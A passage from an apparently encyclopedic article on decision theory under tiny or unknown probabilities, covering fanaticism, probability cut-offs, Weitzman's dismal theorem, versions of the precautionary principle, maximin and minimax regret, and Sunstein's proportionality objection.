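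Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must therefore give up either the general principle that distant events don't matter or the assumption that only the total number of lives matters. The argument for fanaticism survives if the principle covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell asks why anyone would believe the restricted principle but not the general one. The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that one option can't be better than another if it would be no better whatever you learned, and combined with stochastic dominance, that assumption implies that fanaticism is *false*.

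Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and concludes that every consistent view is very strange. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, are among those who resist the case for fanaticism. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, on which a rational person may be fairly fanatical or fairly unfanatical, but not extremely so in either direction. He adds that people are so uncertain about the value of things they can't affect that even opponents of fanaticism will often have to agree with expected value in practice.

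### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

People could avoid fanaticism more simply by treating very small probabilities as zero. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea.

Smith argues that people have limited time and can't calculate with perfect precision, so any decision rule must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that people may ignore an outcome with zero probability, so they may also ignore one whose probability is close enough to zero. He prefers a flexible cut-off, which can be lower for some choices than for others and is compatible with fanaticism. Wilkinson objects that a fixed cut-off would need a margin of error too. If people may ignore anything below one in a million, they may also ignore anything below two in a million, then three, and eventually everything.

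Monton argues that people live only once, so they will never make enough choices for their rare successes to make up for their many failures. Wilkinson thinks this has some force when people pursue their own interests. But how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and if all of them acted on small chances of success, some would eventually succeed. This reply is weak when the odds are one in ten billion. It would take about 7 billion independent choices to have an even chance of averting one disaster, and each choice would sacrifice 10,000 lives.

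Officials who use a cut-off can also reach different verdicts on the same threat, depending on how they describe it. If they ignore probabilities below one in a million, they will still consider the dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting next year. But the chance that it bursts in any given minute of that year is only about one in 500 million, so officials who assess each of the 525,600 minutes separately will ignore the dam altogether.

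Beckstead and Thomas suggest that officials instead rank the outcomes from best to worst, and set aside the worst ones only if their *combined* probability is below the cut-off. The result then doesn't depend on how finely they divide the year, but it still depends on how long a period they consider. A risk of one in ten million a year falls below the cut-off, but over a century it adds up to about one in 100,000, well above the cut-off.

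Another objection is that anyone who treats all tiny probabilities as zero has no reason to prefer a smaller one to a larger one. With the same cut-off, a 9-in-10-million chance of extinction would be no worse than a one-in-a-billion chance. Monton replies that people should break ties by choosing an option that is at least as good as the other in every case and better in some. This works when lowering the risk is free. But if it costs a dollar, the precaution leaves people a dollar worse off in the likely case that no disaster was coming. The tie-breaking rule then doesn't apply, and on this view people should refuse to spend a dollar to save 7,192 expected lives.

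The cut-off also treats nearly identical risks very differently. A harm with a probability just below it counts only to break ties, while one just above it counts in full and can still dominate a decision despite being very unlikely. Peterson's idea that the cut-off is vague softens this objection, because it is also vague which long-odds gambles people should refuse. However, a vague cut-off gives officials little guidance about threats near it, where they would most need help.

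I think ignoring chances below some cut-off makes more sense as a rule for saving effort, since nobody has time to examine every remote possibility, but the rule shouldn't apply when there is good evidence for a threat. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide strikes the Earth about once every 150 million years, so the chance in any century is about 1 in 1.5 million. With a cut-off of one in a million, people would ignore this threat along with the mugger's, even though the asteroid estimate is based on a long physical record rather than a stranger's word.

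### The dismal theorem

Small probabilities can dominate a calculation of expected harm even when nobody has made up the threat. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 studies of climate change and warned of a small but significant chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. His "dismal theorem" shows how the expected loss can then be unbounded, even though every possible loss is finite.

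What matters is how quickly the probabilities fall as the damage rises. In the table, "adds" means the damage multiplied by its probability.

| Damage | Thin tail: probability | Adds | Thick tail: probability | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

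The expected loss with the thin tail stays below 0.12 no matter how many rows are added. With the thick tail, each row adds 1, so the expected loss grows without limit.

Weitzman's theorem assumes a thick tail, which he thought likely because scientists have little data on how the climate behaves far outside its recorded range. It also assumes that warming could leave people with almost nothing to consume, and that each further loss matters more and more, without limit, as consumption approaches zero.

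In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) recounts the economist William Nordhaus's reply that a catastrophe on this scale would require several unlikely things at once. The climate would have to be improbably sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage improbably high, and scientists and governments improbably complacent as the danger signs appeared. Nordhaus also warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about countless other infinitely bad possibilities. They might even start wars to prevent barely visible shifts of power in the far future.

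Weitzman answered with an example about fire insurance. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether you need it, you shouldn't toss a coin, because wrongly going without insurance costs far more than wrongly buying it. In Rendall's numerical version, insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to you if your house burned down. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and you think there is a 60% chance that the first is right. If you followed only the more credible adviser, you would value the insurance at $50 and refuse it. Weighting each estimate by its chance of being right makes the insurance worth about $230, so you should buy it.

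Rendall thinks Weitzman is right about climate change, provided the possible losses are enormous but finite. If the losses were infinite, they would give no guidance, because cutting emissions could conceivably end in catastrophe too, for example through a depression that brought militarist governments to power and led to nuclear war. With finite losses, probabilities still matter, and strong action is justified because high emissions are much more likely than cuts to ruin the future and scientists understand how emissions would do so.

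This seems right, but a finite limit leaves the size of the expected loss very uncertain. The expected loss in the thick-tailed table is 6 if the table stops after 6 rows and 12 if it stops after 12. Half of that 12 comes from outcomes with probabilities below one in a million, about which there is hardly any evidence. The theorem gives a good reason to study the worst cases and insure against them, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend.

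### Whether probability stops mattering

Some defenders of precaution, including the philosophers Petrenko and McArthur, hold that probability hardly matters once a plausible harm is large enough. A limited version of this claim is correct. If a response would remove a threat completely, it is justified on the expected-harm view whenever the threat's probability is higher than the harm done by the response divided by the harm threatened. For a threat to 10¹⁵ lives and a response whose harm is as bad as losing 10,000 lives, this threshold is one in 100 billion. People who agree that the probability is at least one in a billion can therefore agree that the response is justified without settling whether the probability is as high as one in a thousand.

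But they do need to agree on that minimum, and calling a threat plausible doesn't set one, because even a threat that seems almost impossible can pass Resnik's test of plausibility. Probability also matters when a government has to choose between large threats. A one-in-ten chance of extinction deserves far more effort than a one-in-a-million chance, although the harm is the same. A response can also have its own plausible route to catastrophe, as in the story about the depression, and a government that ignored probability would then have no basis for choosing between acting and not acting. The claim is useful as advice not to dismiss large threats too quickly, but governments still need to estimate how likely those threats are.

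### Acting on thin evidence

When there is little evidence for a threat, people might lower their estimate of its probability, set the threat aside or investigate further. The sensible choice depends on why the evidence is limited.

Lowering the probability is reasonable for the mugger's threat, because his story is far-fetched and he would tell it whether or not it was true. It isn't reasonable just because nobody has looked for evidence of danger, since a dangerous chemical is just as dangerous before anyone tests it. People shouldn't raise the probability just to be careful, either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Harris and Holm that systematically giving less weight to reassuring evidence distorts beliefs and could do more harm than good in the long run. The fire insurance example shows that people can be cautious without doing this, since they can buy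 insurance while believing that their house won't burn down.

It makes sense to ignore a threat when the evidence favours neither acting nor holding back. Almost any action could lead to disaster through some chain of accidents, but so could not acting, and usually there is no reason to think one is more likely than the other. The two possibilities then roughly cancel out, so no probability cut-off is needed. Rendall therefore reserves his strictest rule for a few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, where the cause is well understood and the evidence clearly favours one course of action. Gardiner's requirement that the feared outcomes be "realistic" has a similar purpose.

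Investigation is most valuable when the evidence is thin but could be improved. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hypothesis is true. If it is, there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone alive will die, and if the hypothesis is false, there is no danger. The overall chance of everyone dying is one in a million, so the expected harm is 8,000 deaths. If the only response would remove the threat but cause 10,000 deaths, people shouldn't adopt it on the present evidence.

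Suppose a study could show whether the hypothesis is true before the danger arrives. If it is true, the expected harm is 800,000 deaths, and the response would save 790,000 lives on balance. There is a 1% chance of this result, so the study is worth 7,900 expected lives. That is almost as much as removing the threat without any deaths from the response, and the study probably costs far less than the response. This value also limits what people should spend on the study, which partly answers Munthe's worry that existential risks would justify unlimited research. Larger stakes barely raise that limit. If the same threat endangered 10¹⁵ lives, its expected harm would be a billion deaths, so people should adopt the response even without a study. The study could then help only by sparing them the response's 10,000 deaths if the hypothesis is false. There is a 99% chance of that, so the study would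 be worth 9,900 expected lives.

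## The precautionary principle when probabilities are unknown

The value of that last study depended on the hypothesis having a 1% chance of being true. Governments often have to decide what to do when nobody can supply such a probability. Supporters of the precautionary principle offer it for these cases. The principle has several versions, and the two most quoted require different things.

### Rio and Wingspread

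Governments adopted the first version as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The second is a statement that 32 scientists, scholars, activists and treaty negotiators agreed on at a January 1998 meeting at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation. It appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

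| | Rio | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Threats of harm to human health or the environment |
| What it asks for | No using a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, even if science has not fully established cause and effect |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Not mentioned | Whoever proposes the activity |
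| Who should apply it | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists and other individuals |

Suppose a few studies suggest that an industrial solvent causes kidney disease. Under the Rio Declaration, a minister may not refuse to act merely because the link is unproven, but she may still refuse to ban the solvent if a ban would cost too much for the good it would do. The Wingspread Statement applies at a lower threshold of harm and calls on her to take some measure, after an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing. Neither statement specifies how much evidence is enough or how strong the measure should be.

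Someone who judges threats by expected harm can accept Rio without changing their method, because a harm with a 10% chance already counts for a tenth of its size. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, finds it hard to see Rio as more than a truism, since no reasonable rule would demand full certainty before acting against a serious threat. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, people have often demanded just that. For example, regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time someone had, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

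Shifting the burden of proof changes more. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the usual idea is that a company must show that its product is safe to a certain standard before selling it, so opponents no longer have to show that it is dangerous to have it stopped. Critics sometimes take this to mean that the company must prove safety with certainty, which no company could do. Alessandra Arcuri, a legal scholar, points out that shifting the burden also affects what people find out. A company that has to show that its solvent is safe will pay for studies, while one that may sell until somebody proves harm has a reason not to investigate.

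A strict standard keeps some safe products off the market, while a lax one lets some dangerous products through. Scientists normally guard against false alarms, because a mistaken finding misleads later research, but a regulator may have more reason to fear a missed danger. Toxicologists guard against missed dangers when they set a limit for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. The 100 is a safety margin used until better information arrives, and is not derived from a probability of illness.

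### When nobody can do the sum

Suppose a response would cause 50 deaths and remove a threat that would otherwise kill either 10,000 people or nobody. On the expected-harm view, the response is justified if the probability of the 10,000 deaths is above 0.5%. But if experts can say only that this probability is between 0.1% and 5%, the threat's expected harm is anywhere from 10 to 500 deaths, and we can't determine on this view whether the response is justified.

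A common reply is that people always have a probability to use, because they have at least rough degrees of belief about whatever they have to decide. If an official thinks the threat is exactly as likely as drawing one of the 8 lowest-numbered coupons from Kaplan and Garrick's basket of 1,000, her probability is 0.8%, and she should adopt the response.

However, she may find the comparison just as hard with 2 coupons as with 8 or 30. If someone presses her for a single number, she will give one, but she might give a different one tomorrow, so the decision would depend on the day they asked. Defenders of personal probabilities can answer that she has to take a side anyway, since adopting the response makes sense only if the chance is above 0.5%, and rejecting it only if the chance is below. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't help her choose a side. Some decision theorists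 have therefore looked for rules that work without probabilities.

### The dying lake

The best known of these rules is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, examines it as a formal version of the precautionary principle. In one of his examples, a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. People can add a large amount of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Scientists hold three opinions:

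1. Iron will save the lake, which will otherwise die.
2. The lake will recover by itself, with or without iron.
3. The lake will die, with or without iron.

They agree that the iron would do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Hansson counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

| | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
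| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The worst outcome of adding iron is that the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing.

A rival rule, minimax regret, gives the opposite answer. It selects the option whose greatest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an outcome and the best outcome possible if the same opinion were true. For example, if opinion 1 is right, doing nothing leads to −12 and adding iron leads to −5, so the regret of doing nothing is 7.

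| | Opinion 1 | Opinion 2 | Opinion 3 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, people should add the iron to the lake. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke, who defended this rule in 1993 as the better version of precaution, liked that it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst, and adding iron could lead to a worse result than leaving the lake alone. He also points out that maximin requires less information, since people need only rank the outcomes, while they need numbers to calculate regret.

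But because maximin uses only the ranking of outcomes, the size of the harm to the animals makes no difference. If it were −0.01, the worst outcome of adding iron would be −12.01 instead of −12, and maximin would still favour doing nothing. People would have to risk losing the lake to avoid a trivial harm, just because the rescue might fail. Maximin would also reject any other precaution that has a drawback and might not work, if failure would leave people with both the original disaster and the drawback. Minimax regret handles this better, because it favours adding iron as long as the harm to the animals is less than 6, half of what the lake is worth.

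A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a third option, a drastic chemical treatment with a value of −20 if either of the first two opinions is right and −8 if the third is. Its greatest regret is 20, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result under opinion 3 from −12 to −8, which raises the greatest regret of adding iron from 5 to 9. The greatest regret of doing nothing is still 7, so people following the rule should now do nothing instead of adding iron.

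Giving all three opinions the same probability leads to similar trouble. Adding iron then has an average value of −9 and doing nothing −8, so doing nothing is slightly better. But if the scientists who believe in iron disagree about how it would save the lake, someone might list their opinion as two, and each of the four opinions would get a probability of a quarter. The average becomes −8 for adding iron and −9 for doing nothing, which reverses the decision although nobody has learned anything about the lake. Adding iron is better on average only if the first opinion has a probability above 5/12, or about 42%, and nobody can find out whether it does by counting opinions. Hansson later called the mistake of treating decisions like these as if people knew the odds, as they do in a casino, the "tuxedo fallacy".

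Maximin also depends on which scenarios are listed. Hansson notes that people who use it have to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that it is hard to find a principled way to do so. If one dissenter claims that an untreated lake will poison the nearby town, at a value of −100, maximin favours adding iron, however weak her evidence is. An opponent can reverse that recommendation by claiming that the iron will poison two towns, so whoever decides which opinions to list may also decide what happens to the lake.

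### Gardiner's four conditions

Hardly anyone defends maximin for every decision. If one option will yield 7 or 6 and another 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts the rule. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, adapts conditions that the political philosopher John Rawls had proposed for using maximin:

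1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Together, the second and third conditions require that the guaranteed minimum be acceptable. The lake case doesn't meet this requirement, because doing nothing guarantees nothing better than a dead lake. Gardiner's principle therefore doesn't apply, which avoids maximin's strange verdict but leaves people without advice.

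Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the premium is a modest, acceptable loss and going without could mean ruin. The example fits the last three conditions better than the first, since insurers know a good deal about how often houses burn down. He also thinks the principle fits climate change, where the argument turns to whether the conditions hold, and especially to which outcomes are unacceptable. This is an advantage, since people can debate that with evidence and reasons even if they can't agree on a probability.

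The first and last conditions are in some tension. Calling one threat credible and another far-fetched requires judging, at least roughly, how likely they are. People who can do that may also be able to tell that one credible threat is much more likely than another, and following maximin would mean ignoring this.

The second condition depends on who is deciding. A rich country might care little about the extra growth it could get from cheap coal, while a family without electricity would care a great deal. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain could outweigh them. On this reading, the family's interest in electricity is irrelevant whenever such an outcome is possible. This is a much stronger claim than Gardiner's and harder to believe.

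Gardiner supports his principle by arguing that it matches people's intuitions about the main cases for precaution. In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) counters that a collection of precautionary practices used in navigation matches those intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked by strength. If she is right, we should expect precaution to take different forms in different fields, with no single rule underlying them.

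The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon argues for maximin on grounds of justice. She compares the worst cases of two climate policies. In "Unnecessary Expenditure", governments take precautions that turn out to be pointless. In "Methane Nightmare", they take none, and a climate catastrophe makes survival very difficult, if not impossible. McKinnon holds that justice requires making the worst-off people, including those in later generations, as well off as possible. She concludes that governments should take the precautions even if nobody can say how likely the catastrophe is.

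She admits that this argument depends on a particular view of justice. Her second argument, which doesn't, is that people shouldn't impose on later generations conditions that they could not accept themselves and that would destroy the possibility of justice. Both arguments are strong when the wasted money would otherwise have bought luxuries. They are weaker if it would have paid for vaccines or clean water, because then the worst case in which the money is wasted also includes deaths, and some of those who die may be among the worst-off people alive.

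### Whether the principle adds anything

The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is redundant. If people treat outcomes of unknown probability as equally likely and maximise expected utility, they will reach the same decisions wherever Gardiner's conditions hold, and they will also have a rule for other cases.

Suppose a precaution is certain to cost 10, and without it people will lose either nothing or a million. Maximin favours the precaution. With equal probabilities, the expected loss without it is 500,000, so expected value favours it too. Equal probabilities are arbitrary, as the lake example showed, but Bognar's conclusion doesn't really need them, because the precaution is worth taking if the probability of the loss is anything above one in 100,000. Gardiner's second and third conditions ensure that there is little to gain and a great deal to lose, so almost any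 probability would lead to the same decision. The two rules lead to different decisions only if people can't agree that the chance of the loss is higher than some very low figure. In that case, it is also doubtful whether the threat is realistic enough to meet the fourth condition.

A more general version of the redundancy charge is that expected utility theory already lets people treat a loss ten times as large as far more than ten times as bad, so they don't need a precautionary principle to justify giving up a lot to avoid a small chance of a large loss.

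Defenders of the precautionary principle answer that expected utility can be calculated only when there are probabilities to multiply by. Chisholm and Clarke argued that it is useful only for probabilities and outcomes within normal human experience, such as car accidents and house fires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ordinary risk management allows caution but doesn't demand it, since a reckless government can maximise expected utility as consistently as a careful one, whereas the principle says that governments ought to be careful. This second argument is a good answer to the charge that the principle is redundant. But it turns the principle into a moral claim about how much weight large losses deserve, which could apply equally when the probabilities are known.

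Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, reaches a similar conclusion. She compares two reasons for concentrating on the worst case: aversion to risk, which her theory of risk weights describes, and aversion to ambiguity, which means disliking unknown odds more than known ones. She thinks aversion to risk is the better basis for the precautionary principle, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's supporters. An example suggests why. Suppose one threat has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, and another has a chance somewhere between 0% and 2% of killing another 1,000. A planner who is averse to ambiguity will spend more on the second threat. But the people endangered by the first have just as much to lose, and it would be odd to give them less protection because scientists have measured their danger more accurately.

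### Ignoring small increases in risk

Most defenders of the principle accept some risk of catastrophe in return for large enough benefits, and they ignore very small differences in risk. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that a decision rule of this kind is incoherent. His proof uses a minimal version of the principle. Under this version, if one act is *sufficiently* more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, people should prefer the other act, provided that the possible catastrophes are not negligibly unlikely.

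Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, lists the proof's other assumptions:

- **Archimedes:** some non-negligible change in the likelihood of a catastrophe can be exactly balanced by a change in the likelihoods of ordinary outcomes.
- **Dominance:** if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people don't prefer the other.
- **Total order:** preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive.

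Peterson proved that no rule can satisfy all of these assumptions together with the minimal principle. Since he thought the other assumptions reasonable, he concluded that people should not use the precautionary principle to choose between acts.

The philosopher Daniel Steel objected to the word "exactly". Suppose people can describe outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for them only as strong, some or minimal. Then no one can say, except arbitrarily, how much more evidence of catastrophe would exactly offset a better chance of an excellent result. Boyer-Kassem suggests Peterson could reply that better-informed people could in theory make finer distinctions, so an exact balance might exist even if nobody can find it now.

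Stefánsson avoids the problem by showing that the proof doesn't need an exact balance. It needs only that better prospects in other respects can *at least* make up for some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe. He also drops the dominance assumption and keeps only transitivity from the last assumption. The contradiction still follows once he adds a technical assumption, that it is possible in principle to raise the likelihood of a catastrophe enough to trigger the precautionary principle.

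A numerical example makes it easier to see why, although the proof uses only comparisons of likelihood. Suppose a government ignores any increase in catastrophic risk of less than 0.1 percentage points, and its present policy carries a 2% risk. Officials propose ten successive reforms, each of which adds 0.09 points of risk and brings a substantial benefit. The government prefers the first reform to its present policy, the second to the first, and so on. But the tenth leaves the risk at 2.9%, and an increase of 0.9 points is much too large to ignore, so the government prefers its original policy to the tenth reform. Its preferences run in a circle, and if it acted on each of them it would adopt all ten reforms, repeal them and begin again. Two reforms are enough for a conflict, since together they add 0.18 points.

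The expected-harm view avoids the circle because it counts every risk, however small. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, each reform adds 900 expected deaths and is worth adopting if its benefit outweighs them. If ten reforms have separate benefits that each outweigh 900 deaths, together those benefits outweigh 9,000.

Boyer-Kassem argues that anyone who accepts the precautionary principle should reject Peterson's assumption about trade-offs. Peterson himself describes the intuition behind the principle as the thought that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if the possible benefit is enormous. If so, catastrophes and ordinary outcomes are not on the same scale, and it isn't surprising that assuming they are leads to a contradiction.

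Stefánsson replies that two goods can lack a common scale and still be comparable in some cases. Suppose freedom and pleasure both contribute to a good life, and each is measured from 1 to 10. There may be no fact about whether a life with 6 of freedom and 4 of pleasure is better than one with 4 of freedom and 6 of pleasure. But a life with 2 of freedom and 10 of pleasure may be at least as good as one with 3 of freedom and 2 of pleasure. His proof requires only comparisons like the second one.

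Stefánsson points out that most people act as though some benefits justify a non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe. They support research on artificial intelligence, despite scholars' warnings that it could lead to catastrophe, because they hope for fewer road deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses. The view that no benefit ever justifies such an increase is consistent, and Stefánsson admits that he has little hope of persuading anyone who holds it. But most defenders of the precautionary principle, including Steel, also reject absolutist versions of it.

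Boyer-Kassem has a separate objection to Peterson's minimal principle, which considers only the most likely way each act could end in catastrophe. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant that a repair team can approach in two ways. To put figures on his example, suppose the first approach could kill the team through any of five explosions, each with a chance of about 2%, and the second through only one, with a chance of 5%. The first approach is twice as dangerous overall, but the minimal principle favours it because 2% is less than 5%. If someone describes the five explosions as a single event with a 10% chance, the principle favours the second approach instead.

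Stefánsson answers that the five explosions have the same result, so people should count them as one possibility from the start. He concedes that the principle could still go wrong where an act might lead to several different catastrophes, so he applies it only to choices in which each act could lead to only one. That is enough for his purpose, because a general precautionary principle is false if it implies something false about simple cases.

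### Ignoring risks below a ceiling

The government could avoid these circular preferences by setting a fixed ceiling on a policy's total risk and ignoring any total below it. If the ceiling is 1%, for example, all policies below it are acceptable as far as risk is concerned, and the government can choose between them by their other benefits.

However, a ceiling can lead a regulator to approve two pesticides individually but reject using them together. Suppose that each pesticide carries an independent 0.6% risk of causing a catastrophe, which is below the ceiling. If farmers use both, the total risk is about 1.2%, which is above it.

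Stefánsson proves that no rule can avoid this kind of conflict if it has a ceiling and also allows trade-offs below it. Such a rule must violate a principle he calls sub-alternative dominance, which says that if you prefer each part of one plan to the matching part of another, you should prefer the whole of the first plan. For example, if you would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season, you should prefer living in Boston all year.

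This principle has obvious exceptions. Someone might prefer a few drinks to none on any single evening, but prefer never drinking to drinking every evening of the year, because each evening's drinking makes the next more harmful. Two chemicals might also react with each other and do damage that neither does alone. Stefánsson excludes these cases by also requiring that combining the parts not change how likely or how desirable their outcomes are relative to others. The two pesticides can meet this condition because neither makes the other more dangerous, and the conflict comes entirely from the ceiling.

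A regulator who uses a ceiling therefore can't safely judge each pesticide when a farmer applies to use it. She would have to consider every pesticide that anyone will ever propose, all at once. A government might similarly find that it is doing enough to prevent environmental catastrophes in each part of the economy but not in the economy as a whole. Hansson warned in 1997 that caution in each local decision may add up to a lack of caution overall.

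The regulator might give each pesticide a share of the total allowed risk, for example by allowing up to ten pesticides a risk of no more than 0.1% each. This works if she knows how many applications to expect and can measure the risks, but the precautionary principle was supposed to help when nobody could measure them. Dividing the total equally would also rule out a very beneficial pesticide with a 0.6% risk while allowing several nearly useless ones. If she instead approves applications in order of arrival, she rejects the second pesticide only because it came second.

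A ceiling also rules out any increase in risk once a policy reaches it, whatever the benefit. If the ceiling is 1% and the risk is already exactly 1%, a new medicine that would save millions of lives would have to wait if it added one part in a billion. Stefánsson had to weaken his assumption about trade-offs to exclude this case, because the original assumption contradicted the ceiling.

These results apply to precaution as a rule for choosing between policies when people can compare at least some likelihoods, so they don't show that all precaution is irrational. Stefánsson thinks that people can often make such comparisons without precise probabilities. For example, experts might judge that reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would make a warming catastrophe less likely but some unforeseen disaster more likely, and that the first effect is larger. The results don't apply if nobody can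 make any such comparison, and they don't affect precaution as a standard of evidence or as a reason to move the burden of proof. A defender of the principle who wants a decision rule must either allow no trade-offs, accept one of these conflicts, or count small risks in full. The last option brings the principle much closer to the expected-harm view.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework assumes a complete list of possible outcomes. Some of the strongest cases for precaution involve ignorance, where some possible outcomes are missing from the list. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise, as did the human disease linked to infected cattle. Stefánsson accepts that his results don't cover such cases, but he replied in 2018 that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for them.

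In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose a way to include possibilities missing from a decision maker's list. They give each possibility a weight between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs on the list, whereas standard decision theory treats every possibility as either on the list or impossible. They also add one entry, with its own weight, for everything that nobody has described.

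One of their examples is climate policy. Earlier work by Manski and colleagues compared policies by assuming that one of six climate models was correct, although there was no good reason to think so. With the new method, a planner can assign a weight to each model and another to the possibility that they are all wrong.

Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to one, so a planner can raise the weight of one possibility without lowering the others.

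Kaplan and Garrick added an entry for unlisted accidents but left open how to estimate the damage those accidents would do. Dominitz and Manski require only limits on how much better one option might be than another if something unlisted happens.

Suppose farmers can keep an old pesticide or switch to a new one. Under the only listed possibility, which has weight 1, the new pesticide is better by 10. If something unlisted happens, the old one will be better by 20 to 200. The planner can either add up the weighted advantages on each side or minimise the greatest weighted regret.

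| Weight on the unlisted | Weighted advantage of the old pesticide if something unlisted happens | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 to 8 | New | New |
| 0.1 | 2 to 20 | No verdict | Old |
| 0.6 | 12 to 120 | Old | Old |

The weighted sum favours the new pesticide if its advantage of 10 is above the whole range, favours the old one if 10 is below the whole range, and gives no verdict if 10 falls within it. Minimax regret compares only the largest possible regret from each choice, so it favours the old pesticide whenever the top of the range exceeds 10. Dominitz and Manski hold that the precautionary principle applies when people choose the safe option because an unlisted outcome is possible, even though another option looks better on everything they have listed.

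They also considered a weighted version of maximin, but found that it can give absurd results. Suppose that every listed outcome is good, and that someone adds an impossible one with a weight of zero. Its weighted value is zero, lower than all the others, so it becomes the worst case for every option and the rule can't distinguish between the options. The weighted sum and weighted regret avoid this problem. A second requirement is that if people have already chosen the option that would be best if a certain possibility were true, giving that possibility more weight should not make them choose something else. The weighted sum and weighted regret meet this requirement too, but weighted maximin can violate it.

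For a finite list, the weighted sum differs little from an ordinary expected value, because dividing each weight by the total makes the weights add up to one without changing the ranking of the options. So the main innovations are the limits placed on unlisted outcomes and the use of weighted regret. Someone still has to choose the weight and the limits, and the table shows how much depends on them. Dominitz and Manski admit that decision-makers may find it hard to weight unlisted outcomes, and they plan to study how people would do so in practice.

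The example also assumes that surprises will favour the old pesticide. This is often reasonable, because people have had years to discover what an old product does. It is less clear for climate policy. Dominitz and Manski suggest that rapid cuts in emissions may be the safe option, but such cuts would also be new, and could have unexpected effects on food prices or relations between states. If the unlisted outcomes could favour either side, the lower limit becomes negative. However much weight the planner gives it, the unlisted outcomes alone can then never make the weighted sum favour rapid cuts.

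## Proportionality as a limit on public precautions

Many precautions, such as rapid cuts in emissions, could do serious harm themselves. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) uses this point to object to a strong version of the principle, under which governments must strictly regulate any risk to health, safety or the environment that meets a minimal standard of plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however expensive the regulation. Because regulation usually creates plausible risks too, this version forbids governments both to regulate and to hold back. A common answer is that precautions must be proportionate to the threat, but it isn't obvious how to tell whether they are.

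### Risks on both sides

Long trials keep unsafe drugs off the market, but patients may die waiting for a new drug that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal-fired power stations, which add to global warming. The materials that replace asbestos carry their own risks.

Sunstein also discusses arsenic in American drinking water, where trying to avoid every plausible risk does not help regulators decide. A proposal to lower the legal limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The cost per life saved would range from about $1.8 million to more than $40 million. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million per life, the new limit would have to save about 17 lives a year to justify its cost. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would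 drive people to private wells, which have high levels of contamination.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, remember vivid dangers and trust nature more than technology. A drug's side effects therefore worry them more than the deaths of patients who never received it.

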